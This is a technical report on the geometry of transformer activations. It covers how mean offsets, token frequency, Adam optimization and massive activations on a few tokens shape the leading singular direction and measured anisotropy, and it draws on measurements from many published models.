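The MLP's second weight matrix, which maps the activation function's output to the residual stream, does not remove the mean, even if its entries are drawn at random from a distribution with mean zero. Brock, De and Smith (2021) explain why in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*. The entries average zero over all possible draws, but a network uses one particular draw, and each row of that matrix almost certainly has a nonzero average. The matrix W maps the mean μ to a different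 but nonzero vector, Wμ. A random matrix also stretches the mean and the deviations by about the same factor, so the mean's share of the energy hardly changes.

What the second matrix does change is the mean's direction, and this matters once many blocks write to the same stream. If mₖ is the average output of block k, the mean of the residual stream after ℓ blocks is the running sum m₁ + m₂ + … + m_ℓ, plus the mean of the initial embeddings. Suppose each term has length b and any two have cosine c. Then the squared length of the sum is

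b²(ℓ + cℓ(ℓ − 1)).

The sum's length eventually grows in proportion to ℓ if c is positive, but only as √ℓ if c is zero, because the sum is then a random walk. After 512 blocks, the length is about 289b with c = 1/π and 23b with c = 0.

Everett compared these cases in networks at initialization, with 512 feedforward blocks, no attention, and a residual stream 256 coordinates wide. In the one-matrix design, the ReLU's output goes directly into the stream, while the two-matrix design, which transformers use, applies a second matrix to that output first.

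| | One-matrix ReLU | Two-matrix ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between block means | 0.320 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Growth of the mean's length with depth ℓ | ℓ^0.99 | ℓ^0.56 | none beyond sampling noise |
| Top direction's share of energy at the final layer | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The first cosine is almost exactly ReLU's moment ratio, 1/π. According to Everett, with one matrix, every block adds a positive average to every coordinate. All the block means therefore share a component along the all-ones vector, which accounts for 1/π of their squared norm. The rest depends on each block's random weights and is unrelated between blocks. A second matrix maps the shared component to a different random direction in each block, so the cosine drops to zero.

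Any finite sample has a nonzero average, even when the true mean is zero. Everett varied the number of inputs to test whether the measured averages were only sampling noise. The tanh average shrank in proportion to one over the square root of that number, as sampling noise should, while the two ReLU means stayed the same.

In the two-matrix network, the top direction's share of 0.70 is more than twice ReLU's moment ratio. This is because the mean feeds back into later blocks. If all the rows of an activation matrix have the same length, the mean's share of the energy equals the average cosine between pairs of rows. For a ReLU layer with random weights, two inputs with cosine ρ give outputs with cosine

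(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π.

The cosine between the outputs is 0.32 for perpendicular inputs and 0.61 for inputs with a cosine of 0.5. The outputs are always more alike than the inputs, unless the inputs already point the same way. As the rows of the stream become more similar, each block adds outputs that are even more similar. Applying the formula through 512 blocks, starting from perpendicular inputs, gives an average cosine of about 0.70, in line with Everett's measurement. For 100 blocks, which is closer to the depth of the largest language models, it gives about 0.6.

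The remaining 30% of the energy in the two-matrix network is spread over hundreds of directions, so the inputs are still easy to tell apart. In the one-matrix network, almost all the energy is in the mean. Subtracting each vector's own average before a block, as LayerNorm does, slowed this collapse but did not prevent it, because the ReLU that follows creates a new positive average. Gating weakens the effect but does not remove it. Everett found a small mean in SwiGLU networks that grows roughly as √ℓ.

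### Attention and frequent tokens

Attention, which Everett's networks lack, can increase the mean's share of the energy further. The output of an attention head is a weighted average of vectors from different tokens, with weights that add up to one. Averaging preserves whatever the vectors have in common, while their differences partly cancel. If a head attends equally to ten tokens whose deviations from the mean are independent, the variance falls by a factor of ten, so a mean that carried 32% of the energy before would carry 82% afterward. Trained heads often concentrate on a few tokens, which weakens the effect. Averaging within one document also preserves what is specific to that document, which is part of the mean only if all the rows come from the same text.

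The text can also produce a dominant direction, because a few tokens are very common. Davis and Drusvyatskiy consider a matrix in which each token's row has a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. The stable rank of this matrix is exactly 1/p, where p is the frequency of the most common token. In their NanoGPT run, the stable rank was about 26, so the most common token made up about 4% of the text. They also prove that with random token embeddings, the stable rank of the embedded text is at most slightly above 1/p.

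In that case the leading direction isn't the mean. Random embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another, so v₁ points roughly along the embedding of the most common token. That token has a large score on v₁ and the others have scores near zero, so the average score is small and the mean fraction of v₁ is about p, or 4%. The leading direction distinguishes the most common token from the others, but this reflects how often the token occurs, and the model has learned nothing about that token.

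### Offsets that arise in training

Token frequency also has a less direct effect during training, through the optimizer. A language model scores each possible next token i by the dot product of its final activation vector h with that token's output embedding eᵢ, then converts the scores to probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the loss with respect to eᵢ is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)h,

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Both the pᵢ and the yᵢ add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to these gradients and therefore leaves the average embedding where it started.

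Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that, for a token's embedding, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore enlarges the steps for rare tokens relative to common ones. The steps for different tokens no longer cancel, so the embeddings drift together away from the origin.

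This explanation was tested by training models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters with ordinary Adam and with a modified version that uses the same divisor for every token. The mean embedding was 0.40 to 0.82 times as long as the average embedding with ordinary Adam, and 0.01 to 0.14 times as long with the modified version. For the smallest model trained on 20 billion tokens, the ratio was 0.82 with ordinary Adam, 0.03 with modified Adam and 0.02 when the embeddings were trained using gradient descent with momentum. In the ordinary Adam version of that model, the mean therefore carried at most about two-thirds of the embeddings' energy (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

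These averages count every vocabulary item once, but the mean of an activation matrix counts a token each time it appears. How the shift affects activations also depends on weight tying, the practice of using the same embeddings for input and output. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk assumed weight tying, under which the shift enters the residual stream before the first layer. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) traces the shift to the output embeddings, so without tying, it doesn't carry over to the input embeddings.

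Adding the same vector a to every output embedding need not change the model's predictions. It changes every score by the same amount, a · h, where h is the final hidden state, and this amount cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) notes that this shift is harmless when the output layer is untied and trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With tying, the same vectors are also the input embeddings, so the shift also changes the model's inputs and may change its predictions.

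Learned biases are another source of the mean. A layer adds the same bias vector to its output for every token, which shifts the mean without changing the variance. Biases usually start at zero, so they can produce an offset only after training, and many recent language models omit most of them.

Training can also build up a mean in a model that uses SwiGLU. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang et al., 2026) reports that the mean grew during training in Qwen3-0.6B, and that early on both the attention and the MLP modules increased its share.

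### Dominant directions without learning

Brock and colleagues met the same problem earlier in work on image classifiers. They fed random noise into an untrained 600-layer residual network with no normalization, then averaged each channel's activation over all inputs and image positions. A channel corresponds to a coordinate in this report. The squared mean, averaged over channels, grew rapidly with depth and eventually exceeded the average variance. It stayed close to zero at every depth when they removed the ReLUs, so the activation function was the cause.

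Normalization does not necessarily prevent this growth. *Batch normalization* subtracts each channel's average over a batch of inputs, which is centering in the sense used here. Yet *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) found that the squared mean grew in proportion to depth in untrained residual networks that used batch normalization, because the normalization acted only inside each block and the ReLU after it created a new mean. The length of the mean therefore grew in proportion to the square root of depth, as in Everett's two-matrix networks.

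*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) points out that without normalization, the mean shift can become large enough that an untrained network predicts the same label for every image.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) computed the singular values of token representations in complete transformers, using three text samples. In randomly initialized models, one component was usually far larger than the rest. The paper did not test whether that component was the mean, and token frequency or attention could have contributed to it. But because a dominant component can appear without any training, a large first singular value in a trained model is not enough to show that the model has learned a feature.

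## Measured alignment between the mean and the leading direction

A researcher can test whether the leading direction aligns with the mean by computing both from the same activations and taking the cosine between them. Few papers have done this for language models, but many more have measured how similar randomly chosen activation vectors are to each other, which is nearly the same measurement.

### The mean and v₁ in Qwen3-0.6B

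Cao and colleagues compared the mean and v₁ directly in Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained on 100 billion tokens. Their main example is the matrix of inputs to the MLP in layer 27, the model's last layer, after 170,000 training steps. One singular value is far larger than the rest, and the cosine between the mean and v₁ is close to 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. The mean is much less aligned with the other right singular vectors.

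Cao and colleagues also took the cosine of each token's vector with the mean and found that almost all were positive, while the cosines with v₂, the second right singular vector, had mixed signs. They interpret the contrast as evidence that the mean direction is a shared offset. However, the mixed signs follow from the orthogonality of the left singular vectors, which makes the products of the tokens' scores on v₁ and v₂ sum to zero. If every token has a positive score on v₁, the scores on v₂ must include both signs.

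The positive signs are more informative. If the scores on v₁ were normally distributed and 99% were positive, their average would be 2.3 standard deviations above zero and the mean fraction would be 0.84.

To track the size of the mean, Cao and colleagues use the ratio of its length to the root-mean-square length of the rows:

R = m / √(V + m²),

where V is again the total variance. R is 0 if the mean is zero and 1 if all the rows are identical. Its square is the mean's share of the matrix's energy. R also gives a minimum for the mean fraction of v₁. The mean fraction equals cosine² × m²/λ, and λ can't exceed V + m², so the mean fraction is at least cosine² × R². With a cosine of 0.99 and an R of 0.8, for example, it would be at least 0.63.

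The mean, as measured by R, grew most clearly during training in the early and middle layers. The cosine between the mean and v₁ stayed high across layers and checkpoints, often approaching 1. In layer 0, the first singular value was already large and the token cosines were mostly positive after 10,000 steps.

The mean changes direction as it passes through the model. At the early checkpoint, the MLP turned it substantially. At the late checkpoint, attention did more of the turning, and the MLP caused most of the increase in R. A mean vector computed at one point in the network may therefore be a poor estimate of the mean at another.

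The pattern was weaker in the output gradients, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs. The first singular value stood out less, the signs were more mixed, and the mean was less closely aligned with v₁. Subtracting the mean from a gradient matrix before rounding its entries to four bits reduced the relative error only from 13.6% to 13.5%.

For activations, the mean was large enough to interfere with training in four-bit arithmetic. In this format, small blocks of numbers share a scale set by the largest of them, so a few large entries leave little precision for the rest. Cao and colleagues compared each of the largest 0.1% of entries with the average of its column. Early in training, most of these entries were large because they deviated from the average. By the end of training, the squared column average in deep layers was typically about 95% of the squared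 entry, so these coordinates were large for tokens in general. *OffQ* (2026), a different quantization method, instead treats the most extreme tokens as the main source of error.

Four-bit training of Qwen3-0.6B gave a loss 2.70% higher than 16-bit training. Separating the mean from the deviations before rounding reduced this gap to 1.19%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap fell only from 1.03% to 0.81%. These runs simulated four-bit arithmetic on other hardware. They are indirect evidence of the mean's size, because the benefit also depends on the number format.

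Cao and colleagues call the mean offset "a robust structural feature of LLM activations", but their spectral measurements all come from Qwen3-0.6B. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with a related architecture only to compare training methods. The choice of activations may also matter, because Qwen3 normalizes each token's vector before the MLP's first matrix multiplication. If the recorded inputs are the normalized ones, as the paper's focus on matrix multiplication suggests, their vectors have similar lengths and a few extreme ones can't dominate the SVD.

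### An earlier finding in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet

Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, reported an even closer alignment in older models. They ran 4,000 sentences from each of three datasets through the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and the recurrent network ELMo. For each sentence, they compared the average of the last-layer token vectors with what they called the first principal component. The average absolute cosine for the three transformers was between 0.9987 and 0.9995, depending on the model and dataset.

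They then shuffled the tokens from all the sentences and regrouped them into random lists. The table gives the results for news text, including those for Word2vec and GloVe, word embeddings that assign each word one fixed vector.

| | Same sentence, average | Same sentence, lowest | Random lists, average | Random lists, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9994 | 0.9908 | 0.9992 | 0.9930 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9989 | 0.9984 | 0.9989 | 0.9985 |
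| XLNet | 0.9990 | 0.9874 | 0.9994 | 0.9960 |
| ELMo | 0.9957 | 0.9681 | 0.9860 | 0.6836 |
| Word2vec | 0.9590 | 0.8506 | 0.9405 | 0.8497 |
| GloVe | 0.9639 | 0.5014 | 0.9546 | 0.3102 |

Shuffling barely changed the results for the transformers, so the alignment doesn't depend on the tokens sharing a sentence. It also appeared in the last few layers of untrained models, which fits the large first singular values that other researchers found at initialization. The alignment was less reliable for the word embeddings and mostly disappeared for some sentences.

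Wang and colleagues define the first principal component as the direction of greatest variance after the data have been "mean-shifted". Their equations suggest that they subtracted the other kind of mean, rather than the one used for centering. If their component were centered PC1, which doesn't depend on the mean, a cosine above 0.99 with the mean in model after model would be a remarkable coincidence.

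They arrange the data with one token per column, the transpose of X. They require each token's coordinates to sum to zero, explaining that PCA will shift the matrix by its mean anyway. This removes each token's own average across coordinates, as LayerNorm does, but leaves the mean over tokens in the data, except for its component along the all-ones vector. The analysis is therefore uncentered in the sense that matters here, and its "first principal component" is essentially v₁.

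The next step of their argument supports this reading. They form the matrix of dot products between tokens, XXᵀ, and argue that its diagonal entries are about equal and its off-diagonal entries share a smaller positive value. The top eigenvector of such a matrix weights every token equally, so the component it produces is the average. This could not happen if the mean over tokens had been subtracted, because every row of XXᵀ would then sum to zero and the equal-weight vector would have an eigenvalue of zero.

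A simulation in the same paper provides a check. Wang and colleagues drew random vectors whose coordinates each had their own mean and standard deviation. In one version, the coordinate means were drawn uniformly from 3 to 5 and the standard deviations from 0 to 1. Each coordinate mean is then 4 plus a deviation between −1 and 1, and these deviations have a variance of 1/3. Subtracting each vector's own average removes the 4, so the leading direction follows the deviations. The average vector still contains the 4. The cosine between them should therefore be about

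√(1/3) / √(16 + 1/3) ≈ 0.143.

The paper reports 0.149. The number of vectors affects the prediction slightly, raising it to 0.150 for ten vectors, and so does the particular draw of coordinate means. Other ways of treating the mean would give very different results:

| What is subtracted | Expected cosine, coordinate means from 3 to 5 | Expected cosine, coordinate means from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
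| Nothing | about 1 | about 1 |
| Each vector's own average | about 0.14 | about 1 |
| The mean over vectors | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reported by Wang and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.9986 |

They appear to have subtracted each token's own average. This is an inference from the equations and the simulation, but only this reading matches both columns. The finding is therefore good evidence that v₁ follows the mean in these models, but not that the mean points in the direction of greatest variance.

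The paper also suggests that the alignment partly explains why the average of a sentence's token vectors summarizes the sentence well. But the alignment is just as close for random lists of tokens, so it can't explain what the average captures about a particular sentence.

Its measurements for BERT also give the size of the offset. The entries of XXᵀ, divided by 767 (one less than the number of coordinates), average 0.2857 on the diagonal and 0.1100 off it. The diagonal entries measure the tokens' squared lengths, and the off-diagonal entries measure what different tokens share. The mean therefore carries about 0.1100/0.2857, or 39%, of the energy, giving an R of 0.62. As in the random ReLU layer, the mean dominates with less than half of the energy, because its squared length is about 84, while the variance of a single coordinate averages 0.17.

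### Anisotropy and the length of the mean

The off-diagonal entries for BERT are closely related to the average cosine between random pairs of vectors, which researchers often use to measure anisotropy in language models. A set of vectors is anisotropic if the vectors point in some directions more than others. An average cosine near 1 means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

Suppose there are n activation vectors. Scale each one to unit length, call the results x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ, and let u be their average. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives

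n²‖u‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ x̂ᵢ · x̂ⱼ = n + n(n − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors. The first n on the right comes from each vector's dot product with itself. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (n‖u‖² − 1) / (n − 1).

With thousands of vectors, the average cosine ρ is almost exactly ‖u‖², so an average cosine of 0.9 means that the mean of the unit vectors, u, has length about 0.95. High anisotropy by this measure therefore largely reflects an offset from the origin.

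The same number limits how far v₁ can be from the mean. Let θ be the angle between them, and let w be the unit vector in their plane that is perpendicular to v₁. Since v₁ is an eigenvector of M, w · Mv₁ is zero. Substituting M = S + μμᵀ gives

|w · Sv₁| = m² sin θ cos θ.

For two perpendicular unit vectors, the left-hand side is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest variances, s₁ and s_d. Therefore

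sin 2θ ≤ (s₁ − s_d) / m².

If the right-hand side is below 1, θ is below 45 degrees, because v₁ is the top eigenvector. This limit is much tighter than Kim and You's guarantee. In the earlier 45-degree example with m² = 9, the angle can be at most 9.7 degrees, instead of 35.

For unit vectors, m² is about ρ and the total variance is about 1 − ρ. No single direction can have more variance than the total, so

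sin 2θ ≤ (1 − ρ) / ρ.

An average cosine above 0.5 therefore guarantees some alignment between the mean and the leading direction of the unit vectors. The two may still be closely aligned below 0.5, where the inequality gives no guarantee. In BERT, for example, the alignment is nearly perfect even though the average cosine is only about 0.39, going by the dot products above.

The guarantee may not hold for the original activations. An uncentered SVD of X weights each token by its squared length, so a few very long vectors can outweigh the rest. R has the same weighting, and R² equals ‖u‖² when all the rows have the same length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a measure in between, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the rows. This measure is never smaller than R, because the average length can't exceed the root-mean-square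 length.

Some measures of anisotropy do not depend on the mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports average cosines alongside IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread across directions and does not change when all the vectors shift by the same amount. Vectors with equal variance in every direction around a distant mean would have a high average cosine and a perfect IsoScore. Two papers that use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same activations are anisotropic.

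### Average cosines after centering

If an offset produces the high average cosine, subtracting the mean should remove it. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested this on cluster centers, the averages of groups of similar activations. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine between centers from 0.362 to 0.002 for layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 for the vision model DINOv2. The paper describes the values near zero as consistent with centers spread evenly in all directions around the origin.

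*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that subtracting the mean from K vectors makes the average dot product between different vectors exactly −1/(K − 1) times their average squared length. This is because the centered vectors sum to zero, so the dot products between them must cancel their squared lengths. If the centered vectors all have the same length, their average cosine is −1/(K − 1) whatever their arrangement. According to the paper, this undermines evidence in an earlier report by the same team, which relied on such an average.

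So the values before centering are informative about the offset, but the drop to zero is little evidence about what remains. The same problem affects comparisons between layers. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) subtracts each image's average patch vector and then tracks the average cosine between patches across layers. If the centered patches had equal lengths, this average would be the same at every layer, so it can show the pattern the paper describes only if the lengths differ.

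To see what is left after centering, a researcher needs the singular values of the centered matrix or the cosines between particular pairs of vectors. Centering makes those cosines easier to interpret. For example, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) center the vectors before computing any of the metrics in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

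### Offsets in other models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) made the widest recent set of measurements in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through 21 models from five families and computed the cosines of 5,000 random pairs of token vectors at each layer. They also counted the principal components of the centered vectors needed to account for 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two.

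The table shows six of the models at the layer where they appeared to share the most structure between languages. The last column applies the inequality above to the average cosine.

| Model | Coordinates | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Largest possible angle between u and v₁, unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 | 4.7° |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.5° |
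| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.3° |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | 3.2° |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.3° |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.3° |

When the vectors are scaled to unit length, the leading direction is almost exactly the mean in all six models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found similarly high values on a different kind of input, with an average cosine above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. The paper subtracts this baseline before comparing languages.

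The strength of the offset varies across layers. In four of the five families, Holmström and colleagues found that the average cosine rose quickly in the first layers, stayed high through the middle and dropped sharply in the last two. The exception was XGLM-4.5B, where it dipped to 0.57 partway through. At that value, the inequality allows an angle of up to 24 degrees between v₁ and the mean, so v₁ could be a blend of the mean and a direction in which the tokens vary.

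Averaging the tokens of each sentence makes the offset more prominent, as averaging in attention does. Holmström and colleagues measured this effect with a score for how often a vector's nearest neighbors came from other languages. Subtracting the mean changed the score by at most 0.010 for individual tokens but by up to 0.127 for sentence averages. The mean fraction is therefore likely to be larger when X contains averages over prompts than when it contains single tokens.

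Offsets also occur in speech models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) sampled 1,000 pairs of vectors from wav2vec2 and found almost none with a negative cosine. At every layer after the input, one coordinate's average was several orders of magnitude above the next highest. The mean vector in such a model may lie almost along a single coordinate axis, and v₁ could then look like one very important neuron.

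Token embeddings vary more from model to model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. A strong offset in one model's embeddings is therefore weak evidence of a strong offset in another's.

The number of components in the table separates two groups of models with similar average cosines. In OPT-6.7B and XGLM-4.5B, the variance around the mean is spread over thousands of directions, much as in BERT. No small group of tokens appears to dominate, so the mean is probably the leading direction of the original activations as well. In BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, one or two directions hold at least 98% of the variance even after centering. An offset cannot produce this concentration, because centering removes the offset. *Massive Activations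 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces a similar concentration in ten models to massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few token positions. Such tokens barely affect the average cosine, which scales every vector to the same length, but they can dominate an SVD of the original activations.

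## When a few extreme tokens set the leading direction

If massive activations make a few tokens' vectors tens of times longer than the rest, those tokens can account for nearly all the variance around the mean. The leading direction of an uncentered SVD then points toward those tokens, and the mean may point the same way.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these extreme values. It loosely defines a massive activation as one coordinate of one token's vector whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were massive activations, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the vectors for the first token and the first period or line break.

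The tokens with massive activations vary by model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In Mistral-7B and Phi-2, punctuation marks and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", also have them.

The values of the massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these values in LLaMA2-7B with their averages over 100 sequences, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on WikiText stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, but they act as constants, like a bias term.

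Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mainly through their MLPs, add them to the residual stream. In the affected coordinates, the MLP's output is roughly proportional to (g · h)², where h is the token's normalized vector and g is a direction that these coordinates share. A token whose vector lies close to g therefore gets extreme values in all of them, in nearly fixed ratios, while most other tokens get almost nothing. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, which moves it toward g. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. The values stay in the stream until a few blocks near the end add values of the opposite sign.

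Other work supports parts of this account. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies the MLP as the main driver. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that networks without residual connections still produced massive activations in early layers but mostly did not carry them into later layers.

Because the ratios between coordinates are nearly fixed, the extreme tokens in a model have almost the same direction. In LLaMA2-7B, the cosines between them were close to 1 after the MLP wrote its output. The four largest values in that model fit this pattern if 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token and 802 and 477 to another, since the ratios are then 1.69 and 1.68. In an SVD, several rows with the same direction have the same effect as one longer row.

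Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, which receive much of the attention in many heads without contributing content. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even a head with nothing relevant to retrieve has to attend to some token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. Sinks can therefore also contribute to the shared offset of ordinary tokens, in a direction that may differ from the sink token's own vector.

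An attention sink does not prove that a token has an extreme vector, however. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalization step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the rate of attention sinks hardly changed (46.0% and 44.7%). Researchers therefore need to check vector lengths, rather than attention patterns, to see whether a few tokens could dominate an SVD.

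Massive activations are common, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found none in OLMo-2-7B. Setting them to zero also affects some models much more than others. It raised WikiText perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that they still appeared at the start token when the residual stream was split in two, with one part protected from overwriting.

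### One long row among 128

Suppose a sequence has 128 tokens. The first token's vector has length 3,000 and points along a unit vector s, and the other 127 vectors have lengths of about 100. These proportions are realistic, because values of 2,622 and 1,547 on one token already give its vector a length of 3,044. The first token's squared length is 9,000,000 and the others' add up to about 1,270,000, so the first token accounts for about 88% of the total squared length.

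The leading direction v₁ must then be close to s. The matrix XᵀX is the outlier's outer product with itself plus a contribution from the other tokens, so the argument that limited the angle between v₁ and the mean applies here with the outlier in place of the mean. If φ is the angle between v₁ and s,

sin 2φ ≤ 1,270,000 / 9,000,000,

which makes φ at most about 4 degrees. If the other tokens have almost no component along s, v₁ is almost exactly s.

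The outlier adds only 3,000/128, or about 23, to the mean along s, so the mean's direction also depends on any offset the other tokens share. If they share an offset of 50 perpendicular to s, the cosine between the mean and s is 0.43. If that offset is 10, the cosine is 0.92. The table compares both cases with a matrix that has the offset of 50 but no outlier. In all three, the remaining scatter spreads evenly over thousands of directions.

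| | Cosine of v₁ with the mean | Mean fraction of v₁ | Leading direction's share of squared length, before centering | Same share after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, offset of 50 | 0.43 | 0.008 | 88% | 90% |
| Outlier, offset of 10 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 88% | 88% |
| No outlier, offset of 50 | about 1 | about 1 | 26% | about 1% |

In the middle row, v₁ reflects a single token, but a researcher who checked only the cosine would conclude that it reflects something all the tokens share. The mean fraction distinguishes the two cases. The scores on v₁ are 3,000 for one token and about zero for the other 127, so the square of their average is 549 and the average of their squares is 70,313. The mean fraction is the ratio of the two, 1/128. If k of n tokens have the same extreme score and the rest score near zero, the mean fraction is k/n.

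When the outlier is present, the shared offset moves to the second component. In the top row, v₂ points along the offset and has a mean fraction of about 0.99.

Centering barely affects the outlier. It subtracts 23 from every token's score on s, which reduces the sum of squares along s from 9,000,000 to about 8,930,000, a loss of 1/128. In the top row, the outlier's share rises because centering removes proportionally more from the other tokens.

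The outlier's share also depends on sequence length. If each sequence has one outlier, longer sequences add only ordinary tokens, so with the vector lengths above, the outlier's share falls from 88% at 128 tokens to 64% at 512 and 31% at 2,048. Delisle and Tan measured a similar decline in the share of variance along centered PC1 in Pythia-160M, from 87.6% with contexts of 128 tokens to 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049. A roughly fixed number of outliers per sequence predicts such a decline, but the close match between the percentages is a coincidence, since nobody fitted the example's vector lengths to that model.

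Longer sequences can therefore change the leading direction. With an offset of 50, v₁ switches from the outlier to the offset at about 3,600 tokens per sequence, when the ordinary tokens' sum of squares along the offset overtakes the outlier's. With an offset of 10, the switch happens at about 90,000 tokens per sequence. Adding more sequences of the same length doesn't cause a switch, because each one adds its own outlier.

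### Token length and the first singular value

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version of the first step in the example. Let x₀ be the first token's vector and θᵢ the angle between x₀ and the vector xᵢ of another token. Then the first singular value of the uncentered matrix satisfies

σ₁² ≥ ‖x₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ,

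where the sum runs over the other tokens. The proof takes one line. Since σ₁² is the largest sum of squared scores that any direction can have, it is at least the sum along x₀, which is the right-hand side.

Dividing by the total squared length gives a minimum for the leading direction's share. Let c be the first token's squared length divided by the sum of the others', and let α be the average of cos² θᵢ, weighted by squared length. The share is then at least

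(c + α) / (c + 1).

In the example, c is 7.1 and α is close to zero, so the minimum is the 88% found above. The formula also covers an ordinary offset, where all the tokens point roughly the same way. In that case α is close to 1, and the share is large even when no token is unusually long. Distinguishing the two causes therefore requires both c and α.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that σ₁² depended mainly on the first token's length in trained models. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, σ₁² was almost equal to the first token's squared length, and the other tokens' alignment with it contributed little. They also followed six models layer by layer on 7,500 math problems and measured concentration with the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is component k's share of the sum of squared singular values. An entropy near zero means that one component accounts for almost all of that sum. Changes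 in the first token's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in this entropy.

An intervention gives stronger evidence than the correlation. In LLaMA3-8B, removing the first layer's MLP output for just the first token kept that token's vector within a factor of two of the others' length, instead of letting it grow to about 100 times their length. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the extreme values built up in several stages, and only removing all of them eliminated the concentration.

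The same result arises differently in Gemma-7B, where the first token's vector is long from the start and the early layers shorten the others. A check for sudden growth in one token's vector would miss this, but the ratio c would still show it.

The theorem covers only one extreme row. Several extreme rows in different directions could produce several large singular values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the extreme tokens have nearly identical directions, which explains why a single component usually captures them all.

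### Dominance after centering

Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean from the activations of ten language models and still found that centered PC1 explained 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They then left out the first position of each sequence and recomputed PC1. The table shows its share of the variance for contexts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
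|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual start token, the first position accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance. The other rows show that position alone does not reliably identify the tokens responsible. When Llama-3.1-8B runs without a special start token, other tokens apparently have the same effect. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, removing the start token lowered PC1's share from 76.5% to 8.8%.

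The number of unusually long vectors helps explain the differences. They made up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, while first positions made up about 1.3% of the tokens in this kind of data. GPT-2 therefore has few extreme tokens after the first position, while more than half of the extreme tokens in Pythia-1.4B must come after it.

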